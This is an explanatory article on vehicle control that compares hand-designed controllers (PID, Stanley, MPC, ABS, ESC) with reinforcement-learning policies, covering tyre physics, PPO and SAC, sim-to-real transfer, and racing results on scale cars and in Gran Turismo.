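# Reinforcement learning for low-level vehicle control: performance, live learning and safety guarantees

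## What do low-level vehicle controllers do, and where do they fail?

A low-level vehicle controller turns a desired path, speed or acceleration into steering, throttle and brake commands, many times a second. Engineers mostly design these controllers by hand, using equations for how a car moves. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program instead learns by trying out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a trained function (usually a neural network) that maps the car's measurements to a command. Researchers have trained policies to race, drift and recover from skids, mostly in simulators and on scale models, but sometimes on full-size vehicles. Whether such policies could replace hand-designed controllers, or should only assist them, depends a good deal on where the hand-designed ones fail, and those failures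 mostly involve the tyres.

### The control loop

*Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a survey of self-driving race cars, divides the software into perception, planning and control. Perception works out where the car is and what surrounds it, planning chooses a trajectory, and control makes the car follow it. The controller is a function that takes the car's state $x(t)$ and a reference state $x^{ref}(t)$ and returns an input $u(t)$. Another survey, *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020), places control between the computers and the drive-by-wire system, the electrically operated steering and brakes. There are typically two controllers, a lateral one for the steering and a longitudinal one for the speed. They have to cope with gravel, loose sand and mud puddles, which the planner does not consider.

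One cycle of the loop goes as follows. Sensors measure the car's position, heading, speed and yaw rate $r$ (how fast it rotates about its vertical axis). The controller compares these with the reference. For following a path, two numbers carry most of the information: the cross-track error $e_y$, which is the signed distance from the car to the path, and the heading error $e_\psi$, the angle between the car's heading and the path's direction. From the errors the controller computes a command. The actuators then respond, with some delay. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, model the steering delay as a first-order lag,

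$$\dot{\delta} = \frac{1}{T}(\delta_{ref} - \delta),$$

where $\delta_{ref}$ is the commanded steering angle, $\delta$ the actual one and $T$ a time constant. After $T$ seconds the wheels have made about 63% of the turn that the command asked for. By then the sensors have already taken new measurements and the cycle has started again. Their controllers run at 100 cycles a second; at that rate a car on a motorway at 30 m/s moves 30 cm between commands.

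Feedback of this kind can correct for a slightly wrong command, because the next measurement shows the error and the controller can adjust its next command. The correction must arrive in time and push in the right direction. Informally, a controlled car is stable if a small disturbance dies away and the car returns to its previous motion, and unstable if the disturbance grows. (The formal definition of stability bounds how far the state may stray.) A controller that steers too hard given the lag in its actuators can make a mechanically sound car weave from side to side until it leaves the lane.

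### PID, Stanley and MPC

The simplest common method is PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. *Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) gives the steering version, with $e$ for the cross-track error:

$$\delta_{t+1} = k_P\, e_t + k_I \sum_{i=t_0}^{t} e_i + k_D\, \frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

The proportional term steers harder the further the car is from the path. The integral term adds up past error, so the controller eventually compensates for a constant disturbance such as a crosswind. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot. The formula contains no model of the car, so engineers can use it on almost any machine. For the same reason, tracking gets much worse away from the operating point for which they tuned the three gains. For example, a heading error of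 one degree carries a car sideways three times as fast at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s, so gains that suit one speed do not suit the other.

The Stanley controller, which takes its name from Stanford University's winning car in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge desert race, uses geometry instead. In its usual form it steers by

$$\delta = e_\psi + \arctan\!\left(\frac{k\, e_y}{v}\right),$$

with the errors signed so that the steering reduces them. The heading term turns the front wheels parallel to the path and the arctangent term turns them towards it, more gently as the speed $v$ rises. The underlying assumption is that the car goes where its front wheels point. Stanley only steers, so something else has to set the speed.

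Model predictive control (MPC) does contain a model of the car. At each cycle the controller solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ steps:

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \;\; x_k \in \mathcal{X}, \;\; u_k \in \mathcal{U}$$

Here $f$ is the vehicle model, $\ell$ is the designer's cost function, $N$ is the horizon, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the sets of allowed states and commands. The controller applies only the first command, then measures the state and solves the problem again. Ilie and colleagues built a typical MPC as a baseline. Its cost function penalises distance from the path, heading error, speed error and sideways velocity, and rewards progress along the path. Its limits are the track edges and a bound on tyre force. Betz and colleagues call MPC the most popular strategy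 for racing controllers. Because MPC forecasts the vehicle's motion, it can brake before a bend, unlike a controller that reacts only to present error.

Real vehicles often combine these methods. According to *Key Ingredients of Self-Driving Cars* (2019), Baidu's Apollo system used PID for feed-forward control, a linear-quadratic regulator for the wheel angle, and MPC to optimise the parameters of the other two. A linear-quadratic regulator is a feedback law that engineers derive from a linear model and a quadratic cost.

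### Tyre forces

A tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel, at an angle called the slip angle $\alpha$. At small slip angles, the force is proportional to the angle, and the ratio of force to angle is the cornering stiffness. The force peaks near the friction limit, and this peak is called the handling limit. Beyond it, the tyre begins to slide and the force falls, so turning the wheel further reduces cornering.

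Engineers fit various formulas to this curve. The Pacejka model, which Ilie and colleagues use, reproduces the rise, the peak and the decay. The Fiala model is simpler. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use it in the form of a cubic curve that starts as $F_y \approx -C_\alpha \tan\alpha$, with $C_\alpha$ the cornering stiffness, and goes flat at the critical slip angle

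$$\alpha_{sl} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{3F_y^{max}}{C_\alpha}\right).$$

The formula's curve levels off where the Pacejka curve falls. The formula also shows why tyres slide sooner on snow. The greatest force $F_y^{max}$ shrinks with the friction coefficient $\mu$ (the ratio of the greatest tyre force to the tyre's load), so with a third of the friction and the same stiffness, the tyre starts to slide at roughly a third of the slip angle.

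Braking and cornering draw on the same supply of force. The combined force cannot exceed $\mu F_z$, where $F_z$ is the load on the tyre, and so

$$F_y^{max} = \sqrt{(\mu F_z)^2 - F_x^2}$$

with $F_x$ the braking or driving force. Plotted on two axes this limit is the friction circle. A tyre that spends 80% of its grip on braking has 60% left for cornering, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Braking also shifts load onto the front axle, which shrinks the rear tyres' circle just when they have to keep the car straight.

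For a whole car in a steady bend of radius $R$, the tyres have to supply the centripetal force $mv^2/R$ and can supply at most $\mu m g$. The mass cancels, and the fastest possible speed follows from

$$v^2 = \mu g R.$$

On a bend of 50 m radius, tyre grip limits a car to about 21 m/s (76 km/h) on dry asphalt ($\mu = 0.9$) and about 12 m/s (44 km/h) on snow ($\mu = 0.3$). A car that enters the snowy bend at 21 m/s cannot follow any curve tighter than 150 m, whatever its controller does. Braking also reduces the grip available for cornering. On the dry road, a driver who uses 80% of the grip to brake can follow the bend only at about 16 m/s or less while braking that hard.

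### From one tyre to the car

The standard simplification for the car as a whole is the single-track model, which lumps the two front tyres into one and the two rear tyres into one. Its sideways and rotational motion obey

$$m(\dot{v}_y + v_x r) = F_{yf}\cos\delta + F_{xf}\sin\delta + F_{yr}$$

$$I_z \dot{r} = l_f\,(F_{yf}\cos\delta + F_{xf}\sin\delta) - l_r F_{yr}$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways velocities, the subscripts $f$ and $r$ on the forces mark the front and rear axles, $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the axles' distances from the centre of mass, and $I_z$ is the car's resistance to being spun. The second equation is a tug of war: the front tyres turn the car into the bend and the rear tyres hold it back.

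At a given speed, the yaw rate $r$ and the sideslip angle $\beta$, which is the angle between where the car points and where it travels, summarise whether the car is under control. A phase plane plots $\beta$ on one axis and $r$ on the other, and the equations of motion determine how the car's state moves across it. At the origin the car drives straight ahead. This is a stable equilibrium, so nearby states return to it without intervention. There are also equilibria at large $\beta$ and $r$, where the car drifts steadily in a circle with its rear tyres sliding. These are saddle points, which the state approaches from some directions and moves away from in others, so a driver can hold a drift only by constantly adjusting the throttle and steering. In the phase plane that Ilie and colleagues reproduce from earlier drifting research, many starting states move away from every equilibrium, including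 straight driving, and a car in one of these states will not recover without intervention.

Jiang and colleagues derive a condition for the boundary of the stable region. Let $\bar{C}_f$ and $\bar{C}_r$ be the current slopes of the front and rear tyre curves. The car is stable when

$$\bar{C}_f \bar{C}_r (l_f + l_r)^2 + m v_x^2 (\bar{C}_r l_r - \bar{C}_f l_f) > 0.$$

If the rear tyres reach the peak of their curve, $\bar{C}_r$ drops to zero and the first term of the expression vanishes. The rest is negative at any speed, so the car spins. If the front tyres peak while the rear ones still grip, the expression stays positive. The car is then technically stable, but it doesn't respond to the steering and goes straight on towards the outside of the bend.

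### Anti-lock braking and stability control

Ordinary cars already have low-level controllers that act near the limit of tire grip. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines an anti-lock brake system as a part of the brakes that automatically controls wheel slip, using wheel-speed sensors. A locked wheel uses all its grip in sliding and has none left for steering, so the system releases, holds and reapplies the brakes many times a second. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, this lets the driver steer while braking, prevents the swerve caused by locked rear wheels, and shortens the stopping distance on many surfaces.

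Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says* summarises a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Fatal run-off-road crashes were 9% more frequent in cars with anti-lock brakes, and 34% more frequent on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the system is most likely to act. It is hard to determine the cause from crash counts. Still, the result suggests that a controller can do its narrow job well on a test track without making driving safer.

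Electronic stability control (ESC) corrects a car's rotation, or yaw. NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) requires a computer that measures the yaw rate, estimates the sideslip or its rate of change, monitors the driver's steering, and brakes individual wheels to turn the car back. A car oversteers when it rotates faster than the steering angle would produce by geometry alone, and understeers when it rotates more slowly. To correct oversteer, ESC typically brakes the outer front wheel, which turns the nose toward the outside of the bend. To correct understeer, it typically brakes the inner rear wheel, which turns the nose toward the inside. It can also reduce engine torque. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) calls oversteer "spin-out" at the rear wheels and understeer "plow-out" at the front. These correspond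 to the two ways of losing grip in the stability condition above.

In the standard's performance test, a machine makes the car swerve by turning the steering wheel in a sine wave with a pause in it. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate may be no more than 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. A car of up to 3,500 kg must also have moved at least 1.83 m sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start, so a car that barely turns cannot pass. The test surface is dry pavement with a peak friction coefficient of 0.9, so a car can pass without being tested on snow.

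ESC has nevertheless prevented many serious crashes, so a learned controller that replaces it has a high standard to meet. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) compared police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 among models that had switched from no ESC to standard ESC without other safety changes. After adjusting for body type and speed, it found that the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover was 47.7% lower with ESC. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* puts the reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes of any kind at about half, and cites NHTSA estimates of 38% for cars and 56% for SUVs.

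The designers of ESC meant it to keep the tyres in the region where force still rises with slip angle, not to recover a car that is already sliding out of control. Ilie and colleagues argue that past that region, suppressing instability and recovering from it are separate problems. Expert drivers recover with throttle and counter-steering, the same inputs that hold a drift.

### Why hand-designed controllers weaken near the limit

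Below the peak of the tyre curve, more steering gives more cornering force. A controller that relies on this relationship adds steering as the error grows, which makes the slide worse beyond the peak. PID and Stanley controllers have no tyre model with which to distinguish the two regions. An MPC can include one, but Ilie and colleagues used a tyre model that covered only sideways force, because the full version, in which braking and cornering forces interact, was too complex to optimise in real time.

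Even a perfect tyre formula needs a value for the friction coefficient $\mu$, which is hard to estimate from ordinary driving. At small slip angles the Fiala curve is close to $-C_\alpha \tan\alpha$, which does not depend on $\mu$. The curves for asphalt and snow separate clearly only as the tyre nears its peak force, which is late for a controller to detect a slippery road. Some designs estimate the friction while driving and set their limits from the estimate. Others leave a safety margin. For example, Betz and colleagues describe "tube" MPC, which plans for a band of possible trajectories around the predicted one so that the car stays within its limits despite disturbances. Such margins make the car slower, and in an emergency they may rule out the manoeuvre it needs.

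Computing time also limits MPC, because each optimisation has to finish within one control cycle. A better tyre model or a longer horizon takes more computation, and a faster cycle leaves less time for it. One MPC in the survey, on a 1:43-scale car, took 20 ms per solution, which allows 50 commands a second. A short horizon can leave too little distance to brake. Suppose that an MPC sets its own speed, plans one second ahead and approaches the 50 m bend at 30 m/s. Its forecast covers 30 m of road. On dry asphalt the car needs 26 m to brake to the cornering limit, which just fits. On snow it needs about 128 m, so by the time the bend enters the forecast, the car can no longer slow down enough to take it.

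The weights in the cost function also take time and experience to tune. Someone has to decide how many metres of cross-track error are worth a degree of sideslip, and weights that give a smooth ride in normal driving may penalise the large sideslip that a car must pass through during a recovery. Researchers have tried to automate tuning. The TUNERCAR toolchain, for example, uses an evolutionary search to adjust controller gains and properties of the car, such as its mass, to reduce lap time.

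Ilie and colleagues simulated a car starting from 294 states with various amounts of sideslip, yaw rate, speed and heading error. Stanley returned it to straight driving within its lane from 38 of them, and the MPC did so from 43. These figures need care because the grid deliberately included states from which no tested controller could recover, Stanley had to hold a constant speed, and the MPC was not built for drifting. Hand-designed controllers can do much better when designed for the regime beyond the peak. Betz and colleagues report a drift controller that held a real test vehicle at up to 40° of sideslip at speeds up to 45 km/h while following a set path. But each such success has taken a special controller for a special manoeuvre, and nobody knows in advance which manoeuvre an emergency will require.

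### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

RL moves the optimisation from driving time to an earlier training phase. The racing policy of Ilie and colleagues illustrates the terms. The state is the full condition of the car and its surroundings, and the observation is the part of the state that the policy receives. Here the observation consists of velocities, yaw rate, sideslip, wheel speed, the two path errors, and the curvature and width of the track just ahead. The action is the policy's output, here a steering angle and a target speed. Simpler control loops turn these into steering rate and acceleration, so this learned controller still depends on a hand-designed layer. The reward is a number given at every step, here the progress along the track, with a penalty for leaving it.

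Training aims at the largest total reward over time, and not at the largest next reward. The usual total is the return

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

in which $r_t$ now stands for the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function $V(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. It does for RL some of the work that the horizon does for MPC: a state in which the car is about to arrive too fast at a bend has a low value, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In many algorithms one network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, learns the value function and serves to judge the actor's choices.

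Training requires exploration, because a policy that always repeated its best guess would never find anything better. Ilie and colleagues add random noise to the actions and shrink it during training. This exploration led their policy to drift through corners, although the reward has no term for drifting. Exploration also causes crashes, which is the main reason to use a simulator. Their racing run took 120 million steps of 0.01 seconds each, or about two weeks of driving, split across 64 simulated cars in parallel.

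Once trained, the policy doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every cycle. The car only evaluates a small network, in this case one with two hidden layers of 128 units, so training can use tyre physics that would be too slow for an MPC. The simulator still relies on a tyre model with its own assumptions about friction, and errors in that model pass into the policy.

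## How is a driving controller trained by reinforcement learning?

The work starts with measurements of a real car, because errors in the simulator carry over into the policy. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure for a 1:8-scale car, from recorded test drives to timed laps against an MPC and an expert human driver. The car belongs to F1TENTH, a platform for small self-driving race cars now called RoboRacer. The policy was trained only in simulation and then drove the real car without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

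### Fitting the simulator to the car

An expert drove the car by remote control for 36 minutes on several tracks, trying to cover its whole operating range of tyre slip. Sensors measured the steering angle and motor speed 100 times a second, and a motion-capture system (fixed cameras that track the car from outside) measured the car's position and heading at the same rate.

The simulator combines the single-track model with a detailed Pacejka tyre formula. The form of the equations comes from physics, but constants such as tyre grip have to be estimated from the recordings, a step called system identification. The fitting program starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded commands and runs it for 85 samples, or 0.85 seconds. It then adjusts the constants by gradient descent to reduce the squared error between the predicted and recorded motion. It compares whole stretches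 of driving because tiny errors at each step can add up to a wrong path within a second.

The model also includes the first-order steering lag described earlier and a first-order lag for wheel speed. Vehicle models often omit such lags, so a simulated wheel reaches the commanded angle or speed instantly.

### Observations, actions and reward

Every 0.05 seconds the policy receives the car's forward and sideways velocities, yaw rate, heading relative to the track and distance from the centreline. It also receives the measured steering angle and wheel speed, and the latest commands for both. Since the actuators lag, the car's next movement depends on the current steering angle and wheel speed as well as on the new command. The rest of the observation is the curvature and width of the track at points 30 cm apart ahead of the car.

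The policy returns two numbers between −1 and 1. The first sets the steering angle, up to 0.5 radians (about 29°) either way. The second sets how fast the wheel speed should change, up to 5 m/s². The software adds up these changes into a speed command, which a PID loop in the motor controller carries out. The speed command can therefore change by at most 0.25 m/s per step, even if the network's output is erratic.

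The reward is simple. With $p_t$ for the car's progress along the centreline in metres,

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the car leaves the track,} \\ p_t - p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The progress terms add up to the distance covered over a drive, so the policy collects more reward by driving faster. The formula has no terms for a racing line, a slip angle or a braking point.

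The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so progress five seconds ahead still counts for about 37% of its value. A lap of the test track takes less than six seconds, so training accounts for most of a lap at every moment. The MPC in the same study planned 2.67 seconds ahead.

The explicit penalty of −1 cancels the reward for only one metre of progress. When a simulated car leaves the track, the simulator puts it back at a random position. The training code usually counts this as the end of the run, so the car also loses the reward for all its later progress. At 3 m/s, that lost reward equals about 15 m of progress after discounting. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, dropped the explicit penalty and relied on the lost future reward alone. They argue that a separate crash penalty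 makes a policy too cautious to explore the limits of grip.

### How PPO updates a policy

Czechmanowski and colleagues trained their controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm Schulman, Wolski and colleagues described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Training alternates between driving and updating the controller. Czechmanowski and colleagues ran 400 simulated cars in parallel for a total of 120 million steps, or about 69 days of driving. If each car drove the full 1,024 steps between updates, each round produced about 410,000 steps and training took about 290 rounds.

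During training the policy does not output one fixed command. Its network gives the centre of a bell curve for each command, and the car receives a random draw from the curve. Some draws turn out better than usual and some worse, and PPO makes the better ones more likely. To tell them apart it uses the critic's value estimates $V(s)$. After each step the algorithm computes

$$\Delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

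which is positive if the step went better than the critic had predicted. The effect of a steering command may show only later, so PPO adds up the following steps as well, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \Delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\Delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\Delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This sum is the estimated advantage of the command. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. If a random draw makes the car turn into a bend slightly early, and the car leaves the bend faster than the critic predicted, the early steering command gets a positive advantage.

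The next step is to change the network's weights $\theta$. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the command $a_t$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Before the update $\rho_t$ is 1. Simply maximising the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ would raise the probability of good commands without limit, on the evidence of one batch of noisy driving. PPO instead maximises

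$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch and the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good command gains nothing more once it is 20% likelier than before, and a bad command gains nothing more once it is 20% less likely. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a bad command has become 50% likelier, the formula counts the full 50%, so the optimiser still has a reason to undo the change. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not strictly forbid them.

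Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping, because on one task the trained policy scored far below the random one. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) still used $\epsilon = 0.2$, with $\lambda = 0.95$, to train policies for another small race car in only 2.5 million steps.

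### Off-policy learning and SAC

PPO is an on-policy method. It makes a few passes over each batch of driving data and then discards the batch, because $\rho_t$ compares the new policy with the one that gathered the data and is of little use once the two differ greatly. Discarding data hardly matters in a fast simulator, but on a real car, collecting each minute of it drains the battery, wears the tyres and requires supervision.

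Off-policy methods keep old data. The best known in this field is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe in full. SAC stores each step in a replay buffer as a record of the state, the command, the reward and the next state. Such a record remains a true description of what the car did, whichever policy gave the command. The critic in SAC is a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from giving command $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For a record drawn from the buffer, training moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards the target

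$$y = r_t + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2}\bar{Q}_i(s_{t+1},a') - \alpha\log\pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $a'$ is the command that the current policy would give in the next state, so old records can still be used to evaluate that policy. The bar marks a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. The formula takes the lower of two critics' estimates because, with only one critic, the policy would drift towards commands whose value that critic overestimates.

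The policy then changes so as to maximise the average of

$$\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s).$$

The first term favours commands with a high expected return. The second, the entropy term, favours randomness, since $-\log\pi$ is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. This keeps the policy exploring where several commands look equally good. The algorithm automatically adjusts the weight $\alpha$ to keep the average entropy near a target.

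Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without a simulator. The racing policy took 750 times as many steps. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of the algorithms, but the gap explains why researchers who train on a physical machine tend to choose SAC or something like it. Researchers also use SAC in simulation. *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Mei and colleagues, 2020) describes a drifting policy trained with SAC entirely in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

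### Which design choices mattered on the real car

Czechmanowski and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time. Leaving actuator lag out of the simulator slowed the car the most. The resulting policy averaged 6.785 seconds a lap on the real car, against 5.768 seconds for the standard policy. The standard policy began to steer earlier, which made up for the servo's delay. The policy trained without lag had learned on wheels that respond instantly, so it turned in late on the real car.

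The choice of action determined whether the real car could finish its laps. In one variant, the policy set the wheel speed directly instead of its rate of change. This variant did about as well as the standard one in simulation, but on the real car it repeatedly ran more than 20 cm over the track edge and could not complete ten laps without a crash. Cai and colleagues had handled abrupt commands differently, by mixing 10% of the network's new steering output with 90% of the previous command. This smooths the steering but adds lag, since the command takes about seven steps to cover half of any change.

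The third experiment tested domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated run, the program multiplied model parameters by random factors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. In some training sessions it varied only the friction, and in others all the parameters of the single-track model, including mass and weight distribution. The researchers tried $\sigma$ = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 and drove each resulting policy for 20 laps. As $\sigma$ rose, the policies generally became slower and strayed less over the track edge.

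The maximum cornering speed is given by $v^2 = \mu g R$, so it falls when friction falls. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the simulated friction is sometimes 20% below the fitted value, which lowers the maximum speed in a bend by about 11%. This policy has no memory of earlier steps, so it can't estimate how slippery the current run is and has to drive every run the same way. Leaving the track loses all the progress that would have followed, which is far more than the policy loses by taking a bend slightly too slowly. The best compromise is therefore close to the speed that suits the slippery runs, and the policy drives at that speed on a good surface too. With $\sigma = 0.02$, most simulated friction values are within 4% of the fitted value, and the loss of speed is about 2%.

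More randomisation did not always make the policies safer. Policies trained with all parameters varying were slower and strayed further off the track than those trained with only friction varying. Czechmanowski and colleagues concluded that randomisation cannot make up for an inaccurate model, and chose to randomise only friction, with $\sigma = 0.02$.

In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) put more weight on randomisation. Their simulator for a 1:10-scale drifting car leaves out the motor dynamics but runs about 100,000 cars at once, and PPO training took under 11 minutes. They varied the tyre parameters, starting states and paths, and added fluctuating disturbances to the tyre forces. Training without the disturbances raised the success rate in simulated tests from 75% to 80%, but only the policy trained with every kind of variation worked on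 the real car. That policy drifted less accurately on the real car than in simulation: its typical position error grew from 14 to 22 cm on a figure-of-eight path, and from about 8 to 23 cm on a path of varying curvature. Policies trained in a rough simulation with heavy randomisation can evidently transfer to a real car, but these errors would be serious on a racetrack one metre wide.

### Lap times against MPC and a human driver

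In the final test, each driver completed 20 laps of an L-shaped track 17 m long and 1 m wide. The off-track error in the table is the distance beyond the track edge multiplied by the time spent there, per lap. For example, being 2 cm beyond the edge for a tenth of a second gives an error of 0.002 m·s.

| Driver of the real 1:8-scale car | Fastest lap within the track (s) | Average lap (s) | Off-track error (m·s) |
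|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 5.561 | 5.768 ± 0.10 | 0.00216 |
| RL policy trained without actuator lag | 6.430 | 6.785 ± 0.22 | 0.00118 |
| MPC | 5.639 | 5.804 ± 0.17 | 0.00083 |
| Expert human | 5.847 | 5.939 ± 0.19 | 0.01970 |

The policy's fastest lap beat the MPC's by 0.078 seconds and the human's by 0.286 seconds. The MPC was a strong baseline because it used the same vehicle model as the simulator, had tuned weights and compensated for its own computing time. The policy's average lap was only 0.036 seconds faster than the MPC's, and if the ± figures are standard deviations, that gap could easily be chance over 20 laps. The policy also strayed slightly more from the track than the MPC did.

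The policy's lead over the human driver is clearer. He had finished fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars, received the track layout a week ahead and practised for two hours. The researchers acknowledge that he may have been held back by the floor, which was more slippery than the carpeted tracks usually used in such championships. He also drove by eye from a raised position, while the policy received the car's exact speed and position from the motion-capture cameras.

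A car on a road has no such cameras and has to estimate its sideways velocity from noisy sensors. The policy also trained and raced on the same track. Its observations describe the road ahead in a form that would suit other tracks, but the study did not test it on any. A variant that received only its position along the track, with no curvature, was nearly as fast (5.598 seconds at best), even though such a policy could learn only this circuit. A scale car also differs from a full-size one in its tyres, suspension and load transfer, so evidence about full-size cars has to come from tests on them. Other researchers have tried RL for drifting on full-size cars.

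### What a simulator gets wrong, and how training exploits it

The policy that set wheel speed directly scored well in simulation but crashed in reality. This is common because training favours whatever commands earn the most reward in the simulator, including some that earn it only because the simulated physics is wrong.

If a simulator models neither the steering's lag nor its maximum steering rate, the wheels can go from full left to full right in a single time step. A policy can then correct its course by flicking between the extremes without penalty. A real servo can't keep up, so the corrections arrive late and the car slaloms. Sivashangaran and colleagues stopped their scale car from slaloming by adding a penalty for such reversals to the reward, but this approach requires the designer to know about the flaw already.

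Tyres are harder to model because their grip and stiffness change with temperature, load and inflation pressure. According to *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), modelling all these effects accurately is infeasible. Fitting the model to data helps a good deal. In *R-CARLA* (2025), a better vehicle model cut the error in a go-kart's simulated lap time to 1.03 seconds, from 5.48 seconds with the CARLA simulator's standard physics. But good controllers may differ by less than a tenth of a second, as the policy and the MPC did, so a simulator with an error of a second cannot reliably show which is faster.

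Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, use the term "performance flip" for cases in which the best controller in simulation does worse than others on the real vehicle. They recommend comparing several controllers both in simulation and on hardware. They also stress timing. Many simulators deliver measurements at regular intervals and assume that computation takes a fixed time or none, but on a vehicle the programs share a computer and the delay varies from cycle to cycle. They argue that whether a car near its handling limit stays stable depends more on the rare long delays than on the average delay. Their paper offers a framework and no new experiments, but the problem has occurred in practice. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), network delays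 made the steering respond late, and the researchers had to lower the real car's top speed from 2 to 1.5 m/s. Training can include such delays. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds to the simulated commands for racing drones, and the policies flew real drones without further training.

Fitting a simulator to the real car does not guarantee that policies will transfer. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, fitted a Pacejka tyre model to data from their own scale car, but none of the policies they trained in simulation worked on it. They do not identify the cause. It may have been that their policy commanded speed directly, which led to crashes in the Czechmanowski study, or that their car had to estimate its state from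 sensors, without motion capture. They then trained policies with SAC on the car itself. After training on four real tracks and 15 minutes of further learning on a fifth, these policies averaged 10.44 seconds a lap, against 11.50 for an MPC with basic tuning.

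## Does reinforcement learning beat hand-designed control at high speed?

In their review of racing and drifting research, Ilie and colleagues conclude that RL now outperforms MPC at the handling limit. They rely mainly on four results: a superhuman driver in the racing game Gran Turismo, the racing drone Swift, a study that compared RL with MPC on drones, and the 1:8-scale car whose policy narrowly beat an MPC. None of the four involves a full-size car. Researchers have also used RL to drift full-size cars, but those experiments mostly show that a policy can do it, and give little evidence about whether an MPC would do it worse.

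### Gran Turismo Sophy and Swift

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a policy that Sony AI trained for a PlayStation game using a variant of SAC and 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. Within a day or two, Sophy was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It then took at least nine more days, and over 45,000 hours of driving, to gain the last tenths of a second. In time trials on three tracks, it beat a top player by 1.5 seconds in a 108-second lap, 0.2 seconds in a 114-second lap and 1.8 seconds in a 195-second lap. In team races, four copies of Sophy beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52. Sophy gave only ten commands a second, but it received exact positions and velocities from the game. It raced in the same game in which it had trained, so it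 never had to cope with errors in its simulator.

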